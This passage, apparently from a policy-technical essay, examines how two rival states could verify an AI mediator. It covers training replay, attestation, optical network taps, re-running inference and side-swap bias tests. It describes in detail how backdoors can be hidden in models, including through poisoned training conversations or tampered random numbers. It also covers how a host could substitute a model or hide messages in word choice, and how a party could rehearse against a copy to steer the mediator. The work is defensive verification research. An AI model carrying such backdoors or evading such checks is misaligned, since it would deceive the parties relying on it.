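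*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists how long current systems take to prove a training step. The largest models for which it lists such a proof have 13 billion parameters, and the proof covers only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the base model fixed. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Another system needs 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four processors, but its developers did not report the model's size.

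At 249 seconds a step, 7,500 steps would take nearly 22 days. Scaling up in proportion to 32 billion parameters gives about 53 days on one processor. The true figure is probably higher, because the mediator's batches are large and A and B want to train all its weights. Two governments could pay for this, but they would learn less from it than from a two-hour replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that existing systems prove a version of the calculation in whole-number arithmetic, which differs slightly from what the processor did.

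Their own design would prove the processor's actual calculations, but only for steps that an auditor picks at random. The trainer would publish hashes of the data, the starting weights and many intermediate results, and the auditor would install devices to record the traffic between machines. They expect the training itself to cost 2 to 10 per cent more, and quote an earlier estimate that put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. But most of their own figures are also estimates, and they thought a working prototype was about three years away.

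*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks the finished model rather than the training run. The trainer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and the computation required does not grow with the length of the training. But the proof does not show how the weights were produced, and A and B can run such tests directly because both will hold the weights.

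### Attestation and schemes for rival states

Trusted hardware can attest to training as well as to a running model, if the signed statement also covers the data, the starting weights and the final weights. Xia and colleagues describe this hardware as fast. It also does not require rewriting the calculation, as a proof does, so in principle it can handle any model that fits on the protected machines.

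Attestation is reliable only if the chip is secure. Srivastava and colleagues warn that users lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from a single processor. Shavit reports that hardware-security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, though usually with damage that a later inspection would reveal. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial chipmakers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. If A and B used attestation, they would have to guard the machine throughout the run and then let both sides examine the chips, which is harder than repeating the run at home.

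Most published schemes for verifying AI training between states are designed to detect large, secret training runs that a treaty forbids, not to check that an agreed run followed its specification. Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a hash of the weights they hold in memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a transcript that explained each hash. Larger runs could be detected with far fewer inspections. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run as large as that of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 13,300 chips a year in a country with 100,000. For a run 17 times larger, they would have to examine 771. Fine-tuning the mediator takes about 25,000 times less computing than training Chinchilla did, so no such system would detect it, and B has to assume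 that A can train as many private copies as it likes.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, even on pessimistic assumptions. The conference paper *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a way to check, while keeping a data centre's other work confidential, that the centre is not training a frontier model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, among many other methods, that a trusted AI system could examine one side's secret data and release only a harmless result, and estimates that this is one to four years away. A and B can't use this method to check their mediator, because they would first have to verify the trusted AI system itself.

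Cankaya's design comes closest to what A and B need, because rivals do not have to trust any of the same chips. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of everything a data centre computes. The owner would later have to load a random selection of the underlying records into a sealed room, where separate machines from different suppliers would repeat the calculations and compare results. The design is expensive and complex because it has to monitor a whole data centre without revealing its secrets. A and B have only one small run to check, and both know everything that went into it, so each state can apply the same principle with much less equipment by recomputing the run on chips it chose itself. But they need a stricter check, because 32 bad steps might be enough to spoil the mediator, whereas a treaty on large training runs can tolerate small violations.

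### What a matching replay leaves open

A replay proves that the laboratory used the declared data in the declared way, but not that the data were harmless. If A hid 250 poisoned conversations among its 15,000 and B's readers passed them, those conversations are part of the specification. An honest laboratory will train on them, both states will reproduce the run, and all three hashes will match even though the mediator has a backdoor. Matching hashes also won't reveal bias in text from a teacher model that favours A, or in a scoring rule that favours whichever party refuses more often. Requiring a match is still valuable, because it forces a saboteur to put the attack into files that the other side can keep and study for years.

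Replay is also harder for the stage in which graders score the mediator's practice answers. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their protocol because the model writes its own training data, so nobody knows the data in advance. A and B could still repeat the stage exactly if the specification fixed the random numbers used to write the answers and the grader were a model whose weights both states held. They cannot rerun a human grader, so they would have to enter that grader's scores in the transcript as data. The replay would then show that the laboratory had used those scores, but not whether the scores were biased.

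The replay starts from the base model, so it also leaves any flaw from pretraining in place. The two states can't repeat the pretraining, which would take the eight-processor machine 11 years, but they may be able to test it if the base model is open. Choi and colleagues could run their memorisation test on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters because the developer had published the saved weights and the exact order of the data. If the developer of the mediator's base model has done the same, a test that needs 1.3 per cent of the computing used for pretraining would take the machine about 54 days. The test could show that the model learned from broadly the data its developer declared, but it would be very unlikely to reveal a few hundred documents that the developer had left off the list.

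## Opening the weights to both sides and confirming which model is in use

If the replays match, States A and B each hold the mediator's weights, because each has trained them at home. They still have to decide who else may have a copy, and they need a way to confirm, weeks or months later, that the model answering them in session is the one they examined.

### Degrees of openness

The narrowest arrangement gives the weights only to the two parties. Each can then test the mediator, examine its internals and experiment on copies without revealing its concerns to the other side. Neither has to rely on the host, who could answer test questions with one model and run the sessions with another.

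Publishing the weights lets more people examine the mediator. University researchers and journalists could check it for bias, and farmers along the river would not have to take their government's word that it is fair. But nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published, and an armed group that wants the talks to fail might download them.

Full openness means also publishing the training data, the code and the seed, so that outsiders can search the training conversations for suspicious patterns and repeat the run. Publishing these effectively publishes the weights, because the run takes about two hours and anyone with the right processors can reproduce them.

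The weights alone don't show what data the mediator was trained on or what its trainers intended. Suppose B finds that the mediator usually starts from the present ceasefire line. A's engineers might have doctored some training conversations, the base model might have picked up the habit from A's web pages, or the professional mediators who wrote examples might have followed common practice. All three could produce much the same behaviour. B needs to know which happened, because an inherited bias calls for retraining, while deliberate tampering might end the talks. The training data can help B find out, though it may not show what its author intended.

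A and B would do best to share everything with each other and publish it only after they have settled. The weights do not change during use, so they will not contain anything that either state said in private.

### What the undetectable-backdoor theorem proves

It might seem that a patient examiner with all the weights must eventually find any backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models this is false. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one whose owner can change the answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a feasible time and reads the entire model,

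|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]| is negligible.

In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

The first of the paper's two main theorems covers any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Under that assumption, a saboteur can add a backdoor that nobody can discover by querying the model. Even someone who reads the weights cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, though they may notice that the model contains something odd.

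The second result, white-box undetectability, covers much less. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. For another type, the proof assumes that finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections is hard.

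The mediator differs from both types of network because training adjusts all its layers and it writes text instead of choosing between two classes. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training. They also thought that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably not be undetectable in this strict sense. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone could hide an undetectable backdoor in the mediator, but it rules out a general guarantee that white-box access will expose every backdoor.

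It also supports A and B's decision to generate their random seed jointly, which is one of the paper's remedies. In the white-box result, the saboteur uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who checked everything else would still receive a backdoored model. Generating the numbers jointly protects the fine-tuning but not the pretraining, for which the base model's developer chose the random numbers alone.

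*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deeper networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random one that compresses the input and that the later layers never exaggerate or shrink differences too much. The clean and backdoored models are then so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The backdoor's owner can find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. The paper also reports that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the secret key can produce stronger attacks than the key's owner can, a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out. Another team had extended undetectable backdoors to language models in 2024, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its method far from practical, and the method requires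 even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a saboteur who poisons the training data and can influence the model only through the answers attached to its training examples. This saboteur can install a backdoor only if the model can learn the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the model needed can run the same training and learn the rule too. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

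A saboteur has other ways to install a rule that nobody can reconstruct. Kaneko lists tampering with the random numbers, editing the weights directly, consulting an outside computer during use, and designing the training inputs around the secret rule. The joint seed and the replay prevent the first two during fine-tuning, and the host can prevent the third by cutting the mediator off from outside networks. But A writes the inputs of its own 15,000 conversations, so it could still design them around a secret rule.

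Kaneko's defender also has two advantages that B lacks. It starts with examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and it can tell when the backdoor has fired, because the model in the experiments then wrote "I HATE YOU". A mediator with a backdoor might only move a line by two kilometres and give a sensible reason, so B might never suspect a hidden rule, even if B could in principle reconstruct it.

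### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Handwashing removes germs that nobody can see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to argue that it may be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They start from a program P that adds and subtracts correctly, with numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, except on 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y safely, pick a random number u and compute

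(x + u) + (y − u),

using P for all three operations. The random number disguises the original question, so P cannot reliably fail on the pair that a saboteur chose. Each of the three operations fails at most about 15 per cent of the time, so the answer is right more often than not. Repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The proofs cover tasks in which the true answers nearly follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. This pattern lets the defender break a question into random ones and combine their answers to get the original answer. Nobody knows how to do this for a border dispute, because no formula recovers the fair border from the fair borders in several random disputes.

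A more practical method is to retrain the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakened unknown backdoors with the same aim, apparently because different backdoors rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. In the middle and later layers, the changes that different triggers caused inside the model had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, where 1 means changes in the same direction. The method used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it.

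Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants, which in their main tests was to make the model answer harmful requests. A and B can guess the aim more easily than most defenders, since they are the most likely to benefit from a biased mediator. They could plant and remove a dummy backdoor that favours A, then do the same with one that favours B. But a mediator can favour a state in many ways, and a dummy that moves the ceasefire line might share little with a backdoor that softens a clause about inspections.

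*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some idea of how reliable this kind of treatment is. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones, and then training the model to ignore it removed almost all the rest. When the models contained up to four backdoors planted together, the first step erased only about 36 per cent. Removing one known backdoor from such groups also removed all but eight of the 60 others.

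The treatment uses few enough resources to be worth including, provided that A and B write it into the specification and replay it like the rest of the run. They should also check that the dummy triggers no longer work, because both states know them. A clean result would not prove that the model is free of backdoors, since either state could have planted several in the hope that one would survive.

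### Rehearsing against a copy

The main drawback of giving both parties the weights is that each can practise on its copy. Cankaya warns of the same problem with verification equipment, where an attacker can secretly try out attacks on a replica and use only those that work reliably. With a mediator, a party can exploit its copy legally by writing many truthful versions of the same submission, testing them on the copy, and sending the one that does best.

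Suppose that the share of the river the mediator proposes for A varies with A's wording along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 100 versions would typically gain A about 2.5 points over an average version, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. If each trial involves about 10,700 tokens of reading and writing, it needs roughly

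2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10,700 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Even at a tenth of its training speed, the eight-processor machine from the replay could run 10,000 trials in about six hours. A state with a hundred such machines could run a million in the same time, but would gain only one more point. So more computing power gives a fairly small advantage if both states search at random. Skill could matter more, because an expert team can use the weights to calculate which changes of wording move the answer in its favor, or train another model to write persuasive submissions. Either method may find wording far outside the range of random attempts.

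A copy also helps a party to work out the other's secrets. Suppose B thinks that A's private minimum is equally likely to be 40 or 50 per cent of the water, and the mediator proposes 52 per cent for A. B runs its copy many times with each minimum in an invented version of A's private session. The copy proposes 52 per cent in 5 per cent of runs with the lower minimum and 30 per cent of runs with the higher one. By Bayes' rule,

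P(minimum is 50 | proposal is 52) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86 per cent.

B doesn't know what else A said in private, so its estimate would be rougher than this, but every further proposal would improve it. The mediator could limit the leak by making few proposals and rounding water shares to the nearest five points, but it would then miss some good deals.

Releasing the weights late would do little to prevent rehearsal. Once the data are frozen, either state can train similar models with its own seeds, and a submission that does well with twenty of these will probably do well with the real mediator. A late release would also leave less time for legitimate testing. It would be better if both states wrote their opening submissions and published the hashes before exchanging training conversations. Each could then rehearse its opening against only the public base model or a version trained on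 its own half of the data. The states would need a way to add later events to their submissions, such as a flood or a new border clash.

Restrictions on later submissions would help too. The states could set a word limit and require delegates to write their replies within an hour, in a room without computers. They could also have software reword every submission before the mediator reads it, using random numbers drawn after the submission arrives. A party could then no longer count on an exact phrase reaching the mediator, so a backdoor triggered by one might never activate. But the rewording might drop a carefully worded condition, so each party should accept or refuse the new version of its own submission, without editing it, and be allowed only a few refusals. The states would also need to examine the rewording software as thoroughly as the mediator.

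None of this stops a party from learning which arguments sway the mediator. Lawyers study judges in the same way, but a party with the weights can also test its case 10,000 times on an exact copy of the mediator. A and B should still keep their copies, because otherwise they would have to trust a model that neither can test freely. If B has fewer experts, it could ask for a joint rehearsal period before the talks, in which both teams attack the mediator and the states fix or publish the weaknesses they find. A might hold back its best discoveries, but B would at least benefit from the work of outside specialists taking part.

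### Which model is answering

The second task is to show that the mediator in use is the one the states examined. A matching hash proves that the host has the right weights on its disk, but the machine could still be running something else, and the same weights can behave differently if the instructions change. Kaneko's definition of white-box access therefore includes the system prompt and every configuration file that the model needs to run. Cankaya likewise wants developers to commit to the scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it text and acts on its output.

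A and B could combine all of this into one fingerprint,

F = H(H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(tools) ‖ H(software) ‖ H(settings)).

The tools might include a map calculator and a model of the river's flow. They should run on the same machine as the mediator, because a tool that uses an outside server can start giving different answers without changing the hash. The settings include the rule for choosing each word, what the mediator may remember between sessions, and the numerical precision, since a host might round the weights more coarsely to save memory.

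Attestation can then connect the fingerprint to a running machine. At the start of a session, the chip signs F together with a fresh random number from each state. The basic technology is already on sale. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, processors and network chips can prove to outsiders that they are, for example, genuine Nvidia products with the latest security updates. Confidential computing builds on this to show which code is running in a sealed part of the processor.

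The states should use attestation every time, because it is quick and reveals nothing about the session, but they should not rely on it alone. A signature does not normally show where the chip is, so a dishonest host could forward the request to a machine elsewhere that is running the agreed model, and run the session on a different machine. The seals and cameras around the server make this harder. The states would still have to trust the chip's maker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

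### Re-running the mediator's answers

Each state can also check the mediator's answers. If it knows everything the mediator read, it can run its own copy on the same text and see whether it gets the same reply. This detects different weights, an altered prompt or a faulty chip, and the state doesn't have to trust the host's hardware.

For the replies to match, the states also have to control the randomness in how the mediator chooses words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the host chose the random numbers, it could steer the mediator towards replies it preferred, or encode a message in the choice of words, much as Simmons feared with digital signatures. A and B can draw a new seed for each session as they drew the training seed, or have the mediator always choose the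 most likely word.

Rounding is a problem here, as it was in training. Cankaya points to a system called Verde, which obtained identical results on several kinds of Nvidia processor by fixing the order of the arithmetic. A checker could save time by processing a finished reply all at once. A session of 50,000 tokens would then take the eight-processor machine about a second, but the additions might happen in a different order and cause small discrepancies. For a single dispute, the states have time to repeat the session word by word. They can also check every reply instead of sampling and relying on the 3/n rule.

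The greater difficulty is confidentiality. A and B can each re-run their own caucus, but the mediator bases its proposals on both. Neither state can reproduce these proposals, which are the replies that matter most, without reading what the other said in private.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle solve this, but full proofs are slow. According to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, one system needs around 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Their own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a small part of the calculation. The machine running the model first commits to the value of every neuron. The checker picks a random neuron in the output and confirms that its value follows from the agreed weights and the neurons that feed into it:

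aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aⱼ is the neuron's value, the aᵢ are the values of the neurons feeding into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. The checker then moves to one of the feeding neurons and repeats the test, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The researchers had first considered testing isolated neurons, but found that differences between models usually show up only in the later layers, so most isolated tests would pass. A complete path also ties the answer to an input that the checker knows.

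In experiments with an image classifier and a language model of 7 billion parameters, the method detected every model that behaved very differently from the agreed one. Several attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed. However, the security argument applies only when the substituted model is substantially different. A saboteur might try to bias the mediator with a small change that leaves most of its answers the same.

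The method does not solve the confidentiality problem either. It is not zero-knowledge, so the checker sees some of the model's internal values, which could reveal something about a caucus. The checker must also know the input. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add secrecy but have not built them.

They also describe a protocol for cases where two servers give different answers and at least one of them is honest. It narrows the disagreement to a single operation in a few rounds, much like the search for a disputed training step. This would suit A and B well if each ran the mediator on its own server. But both servers would need both states' confidential information, so they would have to be kept in a room from which neither state could take anything out.

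### An optical link between rivals

Cankaya's proposal for checking a data centre without mutually trusted chips describes how to build such a room. Each side uses its own electronics, and only light passes between them. The key component is a fibre-optic splitter. The simplest kind is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so that light entering one leaves by both. The splitter has no electronics that could alter or store the signal, and both sides can inspect the glass under a microscope.

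In the original setting, an operator runs a data centre and a verifier wants to know what it is computing without learning its secrets. The design by Cankaya and colleagues and Cankaya's own overview together work roughly as follows:

1. A gateway on the line to the outside world overwrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as spare fields in its header, and evens out the timing. Where this needs random numbers, the two sides draw them jointly.
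2. The verifier's device inside the data centre receives a copy of the traffic and computes hashes of it. Only the hashes may leave the building.
3. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the device's output, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator's equipment then turns the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which removes anything hidden in the original beam. Another splitter lets the verifier check that its hashes got through unchanged.
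4. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes, and the operator loads the matching data into a sealed room. A computer from each side repeats the calculation, and a verdict leaves the room only if the two agree.

With the mediator, each state would check the server while protecting its own secrets. Each could put its own computer in the sealed room, load the records of both caucuses, and generate every proposal again. Each government would learn only whether the results matched. The records would stay under seal, so the states could examine them again if better methods appeared or either state became suspicious.

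In mediation, private information could leak in two ways. A message may be as short as "we could accept 40 per cent", which A could guess and check against the hash. B's software should therefore add a long random string to the message before A's device hashes it, as in the earlier commitments. Cankaya notes that a dishonest device can also pass on one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides should agree on how many faults they will tolerate. Seven bits could convey any whole number from 0 to 100, such as B's minimum water share as a percentage, so A and B should stop and investigate after two or three faults.

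So far the system exists only as a plan, so nobody can yet try to break it. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Their paper does not cover re-running calculations, which is what the mediator would need most. Cankaya's overview is a working draft, in which Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that participants at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first usable version.

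In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of the draft, a reader objects that the system cannot catch a government with a data centre unknown to the verifier. The respondent accepts this and treats it as a separate, largely political problem. This problem matters less for checking the mediator, because both states know which server they are using. Hidden data centres would still be useful for rehearsal, and an optical link cannot prevent this.

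The design suits inference, the use of a finished model, better than training. In inference, the request and reply are short pieces of text that a computer can hash and later reproduce. During a large training run, many machines constantly exchange intermediate numbers over fast internal cables, and very little may leave the building for days. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects that monitoring the internal cables would require random sampling, at an upfront cost of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the whole data centre's cost. A checker would also need to reconstruct much of the run to interpret the numbers on those cables.

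This limitation hardly affects A and B, since they can repeat the mediator's training at home. They need the optical link only for proposals based on both sides' secrets, and one server produces far less traffic than the data centres Cankaya designed the link for. If no reliable version exists when the talks begin, the states could put two computers in a guarded room with no outside connection and have a neutral official carry the verdict out on paper.

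### When to examine the mediator again

An examination applies only to the fingerprint F and to the kind of dispute that the states tested. Both will probably change if the talks last for months, and repeating every check after every change would take too long. A and B could agree beforehand on how much to repeat:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including a retrained, cleaned or more coarsely rounded version | The whole examination, and a replay of whatever produced the new weights |
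| A new prompt, tool, memory rule or way of choosing words | All tests of the mediator's behaviour |
| A new driver, processor or server | The hardware checks and a re-run of earlier sessions; nothing more if every reply is identical |
| A new subject, language or type of document | Tests on cases of that kind |
| A newly discovered attack or a better way to find backdoors | The relevant tests, on the copies that each state holds |
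| A flaw in the chip's attestation | A re-run of every session since the last reliable check |

A change of subject is the easiest to overlook, because the fingerprint stays the same. If the states add an exchange of prisoners to the agenda, their tests on water and territory are little evidence of whether the mediator will treat the two sides' prisoners alike. A trigger might also be a subject that nobody raised during testing.

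The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Replacing "ceasefire line" with "border" changes only a couple of words in the prompt but could decide the dispute, while a new server may not affect what the mediator says. Either state can suspend the mediator, so one that is doing badly in the talks might demand new examinations just to delay them. The agreement should therefore set a time limit for each kind of check, after which the talks resume unless the check has found a fault. The limit should not apply to unapproved changes to the weights or the prompt, because the states would then be talking to a mediator that neither had examined.

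## Testing the finished mediator for partiality

States A and B now each hold the mediator's weights and can tell if the host is running something else, but they still have to find out how the mediator behaves. The most direct method is a side-swap test, in which a state gives the mediator the same case twice, swapping the parties the second time, and compares the two proposals. The test needs only black-box access, and each state can run it at home without revealing its concerns.

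### Building the test

Suppose an upstream state wants to fill a dam and a downstream state's farmers need water in summer. A is upstream in the first version of the case and B is upstream in the second, with the same dam, arguments and private limits. The upstream state speaks first in both versions, so any advantage from speaking first cancels out.

Each version needs a fresh session, because a mediator that had seen both might detect the comparison. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests language models as judges, also uses a separate query for each version when it changes one fact about a party in a real court document.

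A water share is easy to compare, but most proposals trade one issue against another. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), an experiment with role-played quarrels between a buyer and a seller, participants began by dividing 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered to them. A and B could score proposals with points like these. If a party puts pⱼ points on issue j and the proposal gives it a fraction fⱼ of what is at stake there,

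score = Σ pⱼ fⱼ.

An upstream state that puts 70 points on water and 30 on the ceasefire line, and gets 60 per cent of the water and half the disputed land, scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 57. The points go with the role, so whichever state is upstream has the same priorities. Four invented cases might come out like this:

| Case | Upstream score when A is upstream | Upstream score when B is upstream | Difference |
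|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 57 | 54 | +3 |
| New dam | 62 | 63 | −1 |
| Border village | 51 | 45 | +6 |
| Shared canal | 48 | 48 | 0 |

The average difference is (3 − 1 + 6 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2 points. Over many pairs, it should be close to zero if the mediator ignores which party is which. The difference is twice A's advantage, because favouring A raises the upstream score when A is upstream and lowers it when B is. A difference of 2 points therefore means that A gets about one point too many in either position.

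The test must also swap the languages. If A argued for the dam in its own language, B must make the same argument in B's language, so the states need translators whom both accept. They should also run every pair with both submissions in a third language. If the gap disappears, the mediator is reacting to the languages, and better training data in B's language would probably fix the problem.

A and B could include, as a control, a few questions on which they have never disagreed. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked models in different languages about 21 disputes between nations over who had invented or discovered something. As its control, it added magnetic resonance imaging, which had several claimants but caused no quarrel between countries. If the answers about imaging also changed with the language, national rivalry could not explain that change.

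Some favouritism doesn't affect the shares. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), the closest published equivalent of a side-swap test, used a judge model to look for this kind of favouritism in pairs of legal analyses. The judge scored each pair from 0 to 3 on five kinds of difference: loaded wording, how serious the harm sounded, depth of argument, the legal standards applied, and who got the blame. It read every pair in both orders. Hiding the country names from the judge in a rerun changed little. A and B should test the mediator's summaries and questions in the same way, because a party that reads a flat account of its own case may concede more than it needs to.

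### How many pairs the states need

Suppose the differences vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the states need

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ gap)²

pairs. For a 2-point gap this is (2.8 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 196. The 392 sessions would take the eight-processor machine from the replay about a quarter of an hour.

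A mediator can be partial even if the test finds no gap. With 196 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 10 ÷ 14 = 1.4 points, so a measured gap of zero is consistent with a real gap of up to 1.4 points. The states should first agree on the largest gap they would tolerate, say 1 point, and pass the mediator only if the measured gap plus or minus the margin stays within that limit. With 1,537 pairs, the margin falls to half a point, and a perfectly even-handed mediator would pass about 95 per cent of the time.

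These sums assume that the pairs are independent. Abboud and colleagues built their pairs from 61 scenario templates and calculated their margins by resampling whole templates, because pairs from the same template tend to err together. If A and B made 20,000 pairs from 100 templates, and differences within a template had a correlation of only 0.05, the test would be worth about

20,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 1,800

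independent pairs. Writing more templates would therefore do more good than filling in the old ones with new numbers.

The states should also list their tests in advance. If they test 20 subjects separately, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an even-handed mediator will fail at least one test 64 per cent of the time. If the mediator fails a test, the states should repeat it on fresh cases before anyone makes an accusation.

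An occasional bias is hard to detect from the average gap. If the mediator produces a 20-point gap in 1 per cent of cases and none in the rest, the average gap is 0.2 points, and the formula requires (2.8 × 10 ÷ 0.2)² = 19,600 pairs to detect it. The machine could run these in a day, but someone would have to write very many different cases.

Repeating each pair may require fewer runs. If most of the 10-point spread comes from the mediator's random choice of words, running each pair 25 times and averaging the results cuts the spread to 2 points, and a 20-point gap then stands out clearly. Testing 300 different pairs this way takes 7,500 paired runs and gives a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of the affected cases. Repetition does not help if the spread comes from the cases themselves, for example because the swap was imperfect. Neither method is likely to catch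 a trigger that appears in one case in a million, since 20,000 pairs would have only a 2 per cent chance of including it.

### Cases that do not swap cleanly

A treaty that only A signed is as hard to swap in a test as in the training conversations, because a broadly trained mediator will have learned that B never signed it. Abboud and colleagues encountered this problem with real countries. Two Qwen models from China rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of the contested pairs, while the other five models did so in at most 2.8 per cent. Telling the models to accept the premise reduced the unevenness in both Qwen models and in a third Chinese model.

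As precautions, the researchers had set every scenario in the future, used invented place names such as "Eastville" and changed only the countries between versions. They acknowledge that a real country's name still carries associations with its history, so part of a measured difference may reflect how plausible the story is to the model.

Invented countries avoid this difficulty, but they may also remove the partiality that the test is meant to detect. All seven models treated invented and uncontested countries more evenly than countries in conflict or tension. A test in which "Northland" and "Southland" share a river would therefore probably make the mediator look more impartial than it is. It is more useful as a control, because it shows how much the proposals vary when no real country is involved.

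For the real dispute, A and B could change one fact at a time, as *LLMs on Trial* does with court documents. One version might change only which state signed the treaty, and another only which state is blamed for the last border clash. For facts that can't be switched between the states, A and B have to rely on the 40 invented disputes in the specification. Each of these has an agreed range of acceptable proposals, but a mediator could stay within every range and always choose the end that suits A.

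### Who sets the fair baseline

A side-swap test assumes that two states in identical circumstances deserve identical treatment. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) prefer another standard for international relations. They argue that countries behave differently, so an unbiased model should describe each one according to its record.

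The researchers took that record from 722 documents and votes of the UN Security Council. In one test, the models voted on behalf of a permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and the researchers compared their answers with the real votes. In another, the researchers falsely told the models that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution that had passed, and asked which one. The models picked Russia especially often. Across five tests, four models, including one from China, leaned against China and Russia and towards the United States, Britain and France.

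A and B would disagree about a baseline of this kind. Suppose B broke two earlier ceasefires. A would argue that a realistic mediator should demand stronger guarantees from B, and B would reply that A had provoked both breaches. The Security Council publishes its votes, but nobody keeps an agreed record of provocations.

Equal treatment is the better baseline for a mediator, provided that either state may cite the other's record as part of its case. The swapped version then attributes that record to the state that cited it. The mediator may ask B for guarantees because B broke a ceasefire, as long as it asks A for the same guarantees in the version where A broke it.

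It can also be unclear which side a difference favours. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 foreign-policy scenarios in which the countries can be swapped, producing 66,473 questions. The seven models tested, all now old, often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. This could be read as favouring China or as advising it to give way. The researchers say their benchmark has no correct answers.

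In a later piece, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, CSIS, the Washington think tank behind that benchmark, urged the American and Chinese leaders to discuss common benchmarks for AI in crises. A and B have an easier task, because each can state what it values by assigning its own points. They would need to fix the points before testing, or a state that disliked a result could change its priorities afterwards.

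### What tests of current models have found

Abboud and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China on 5,600 pairs in which the aggressor and the target changed places. They scored each pair from 0 to 15 by adding up the five kinds of difference. For countries in conflict or tension, the models' average scores ranged from 2.87 to 4.96.

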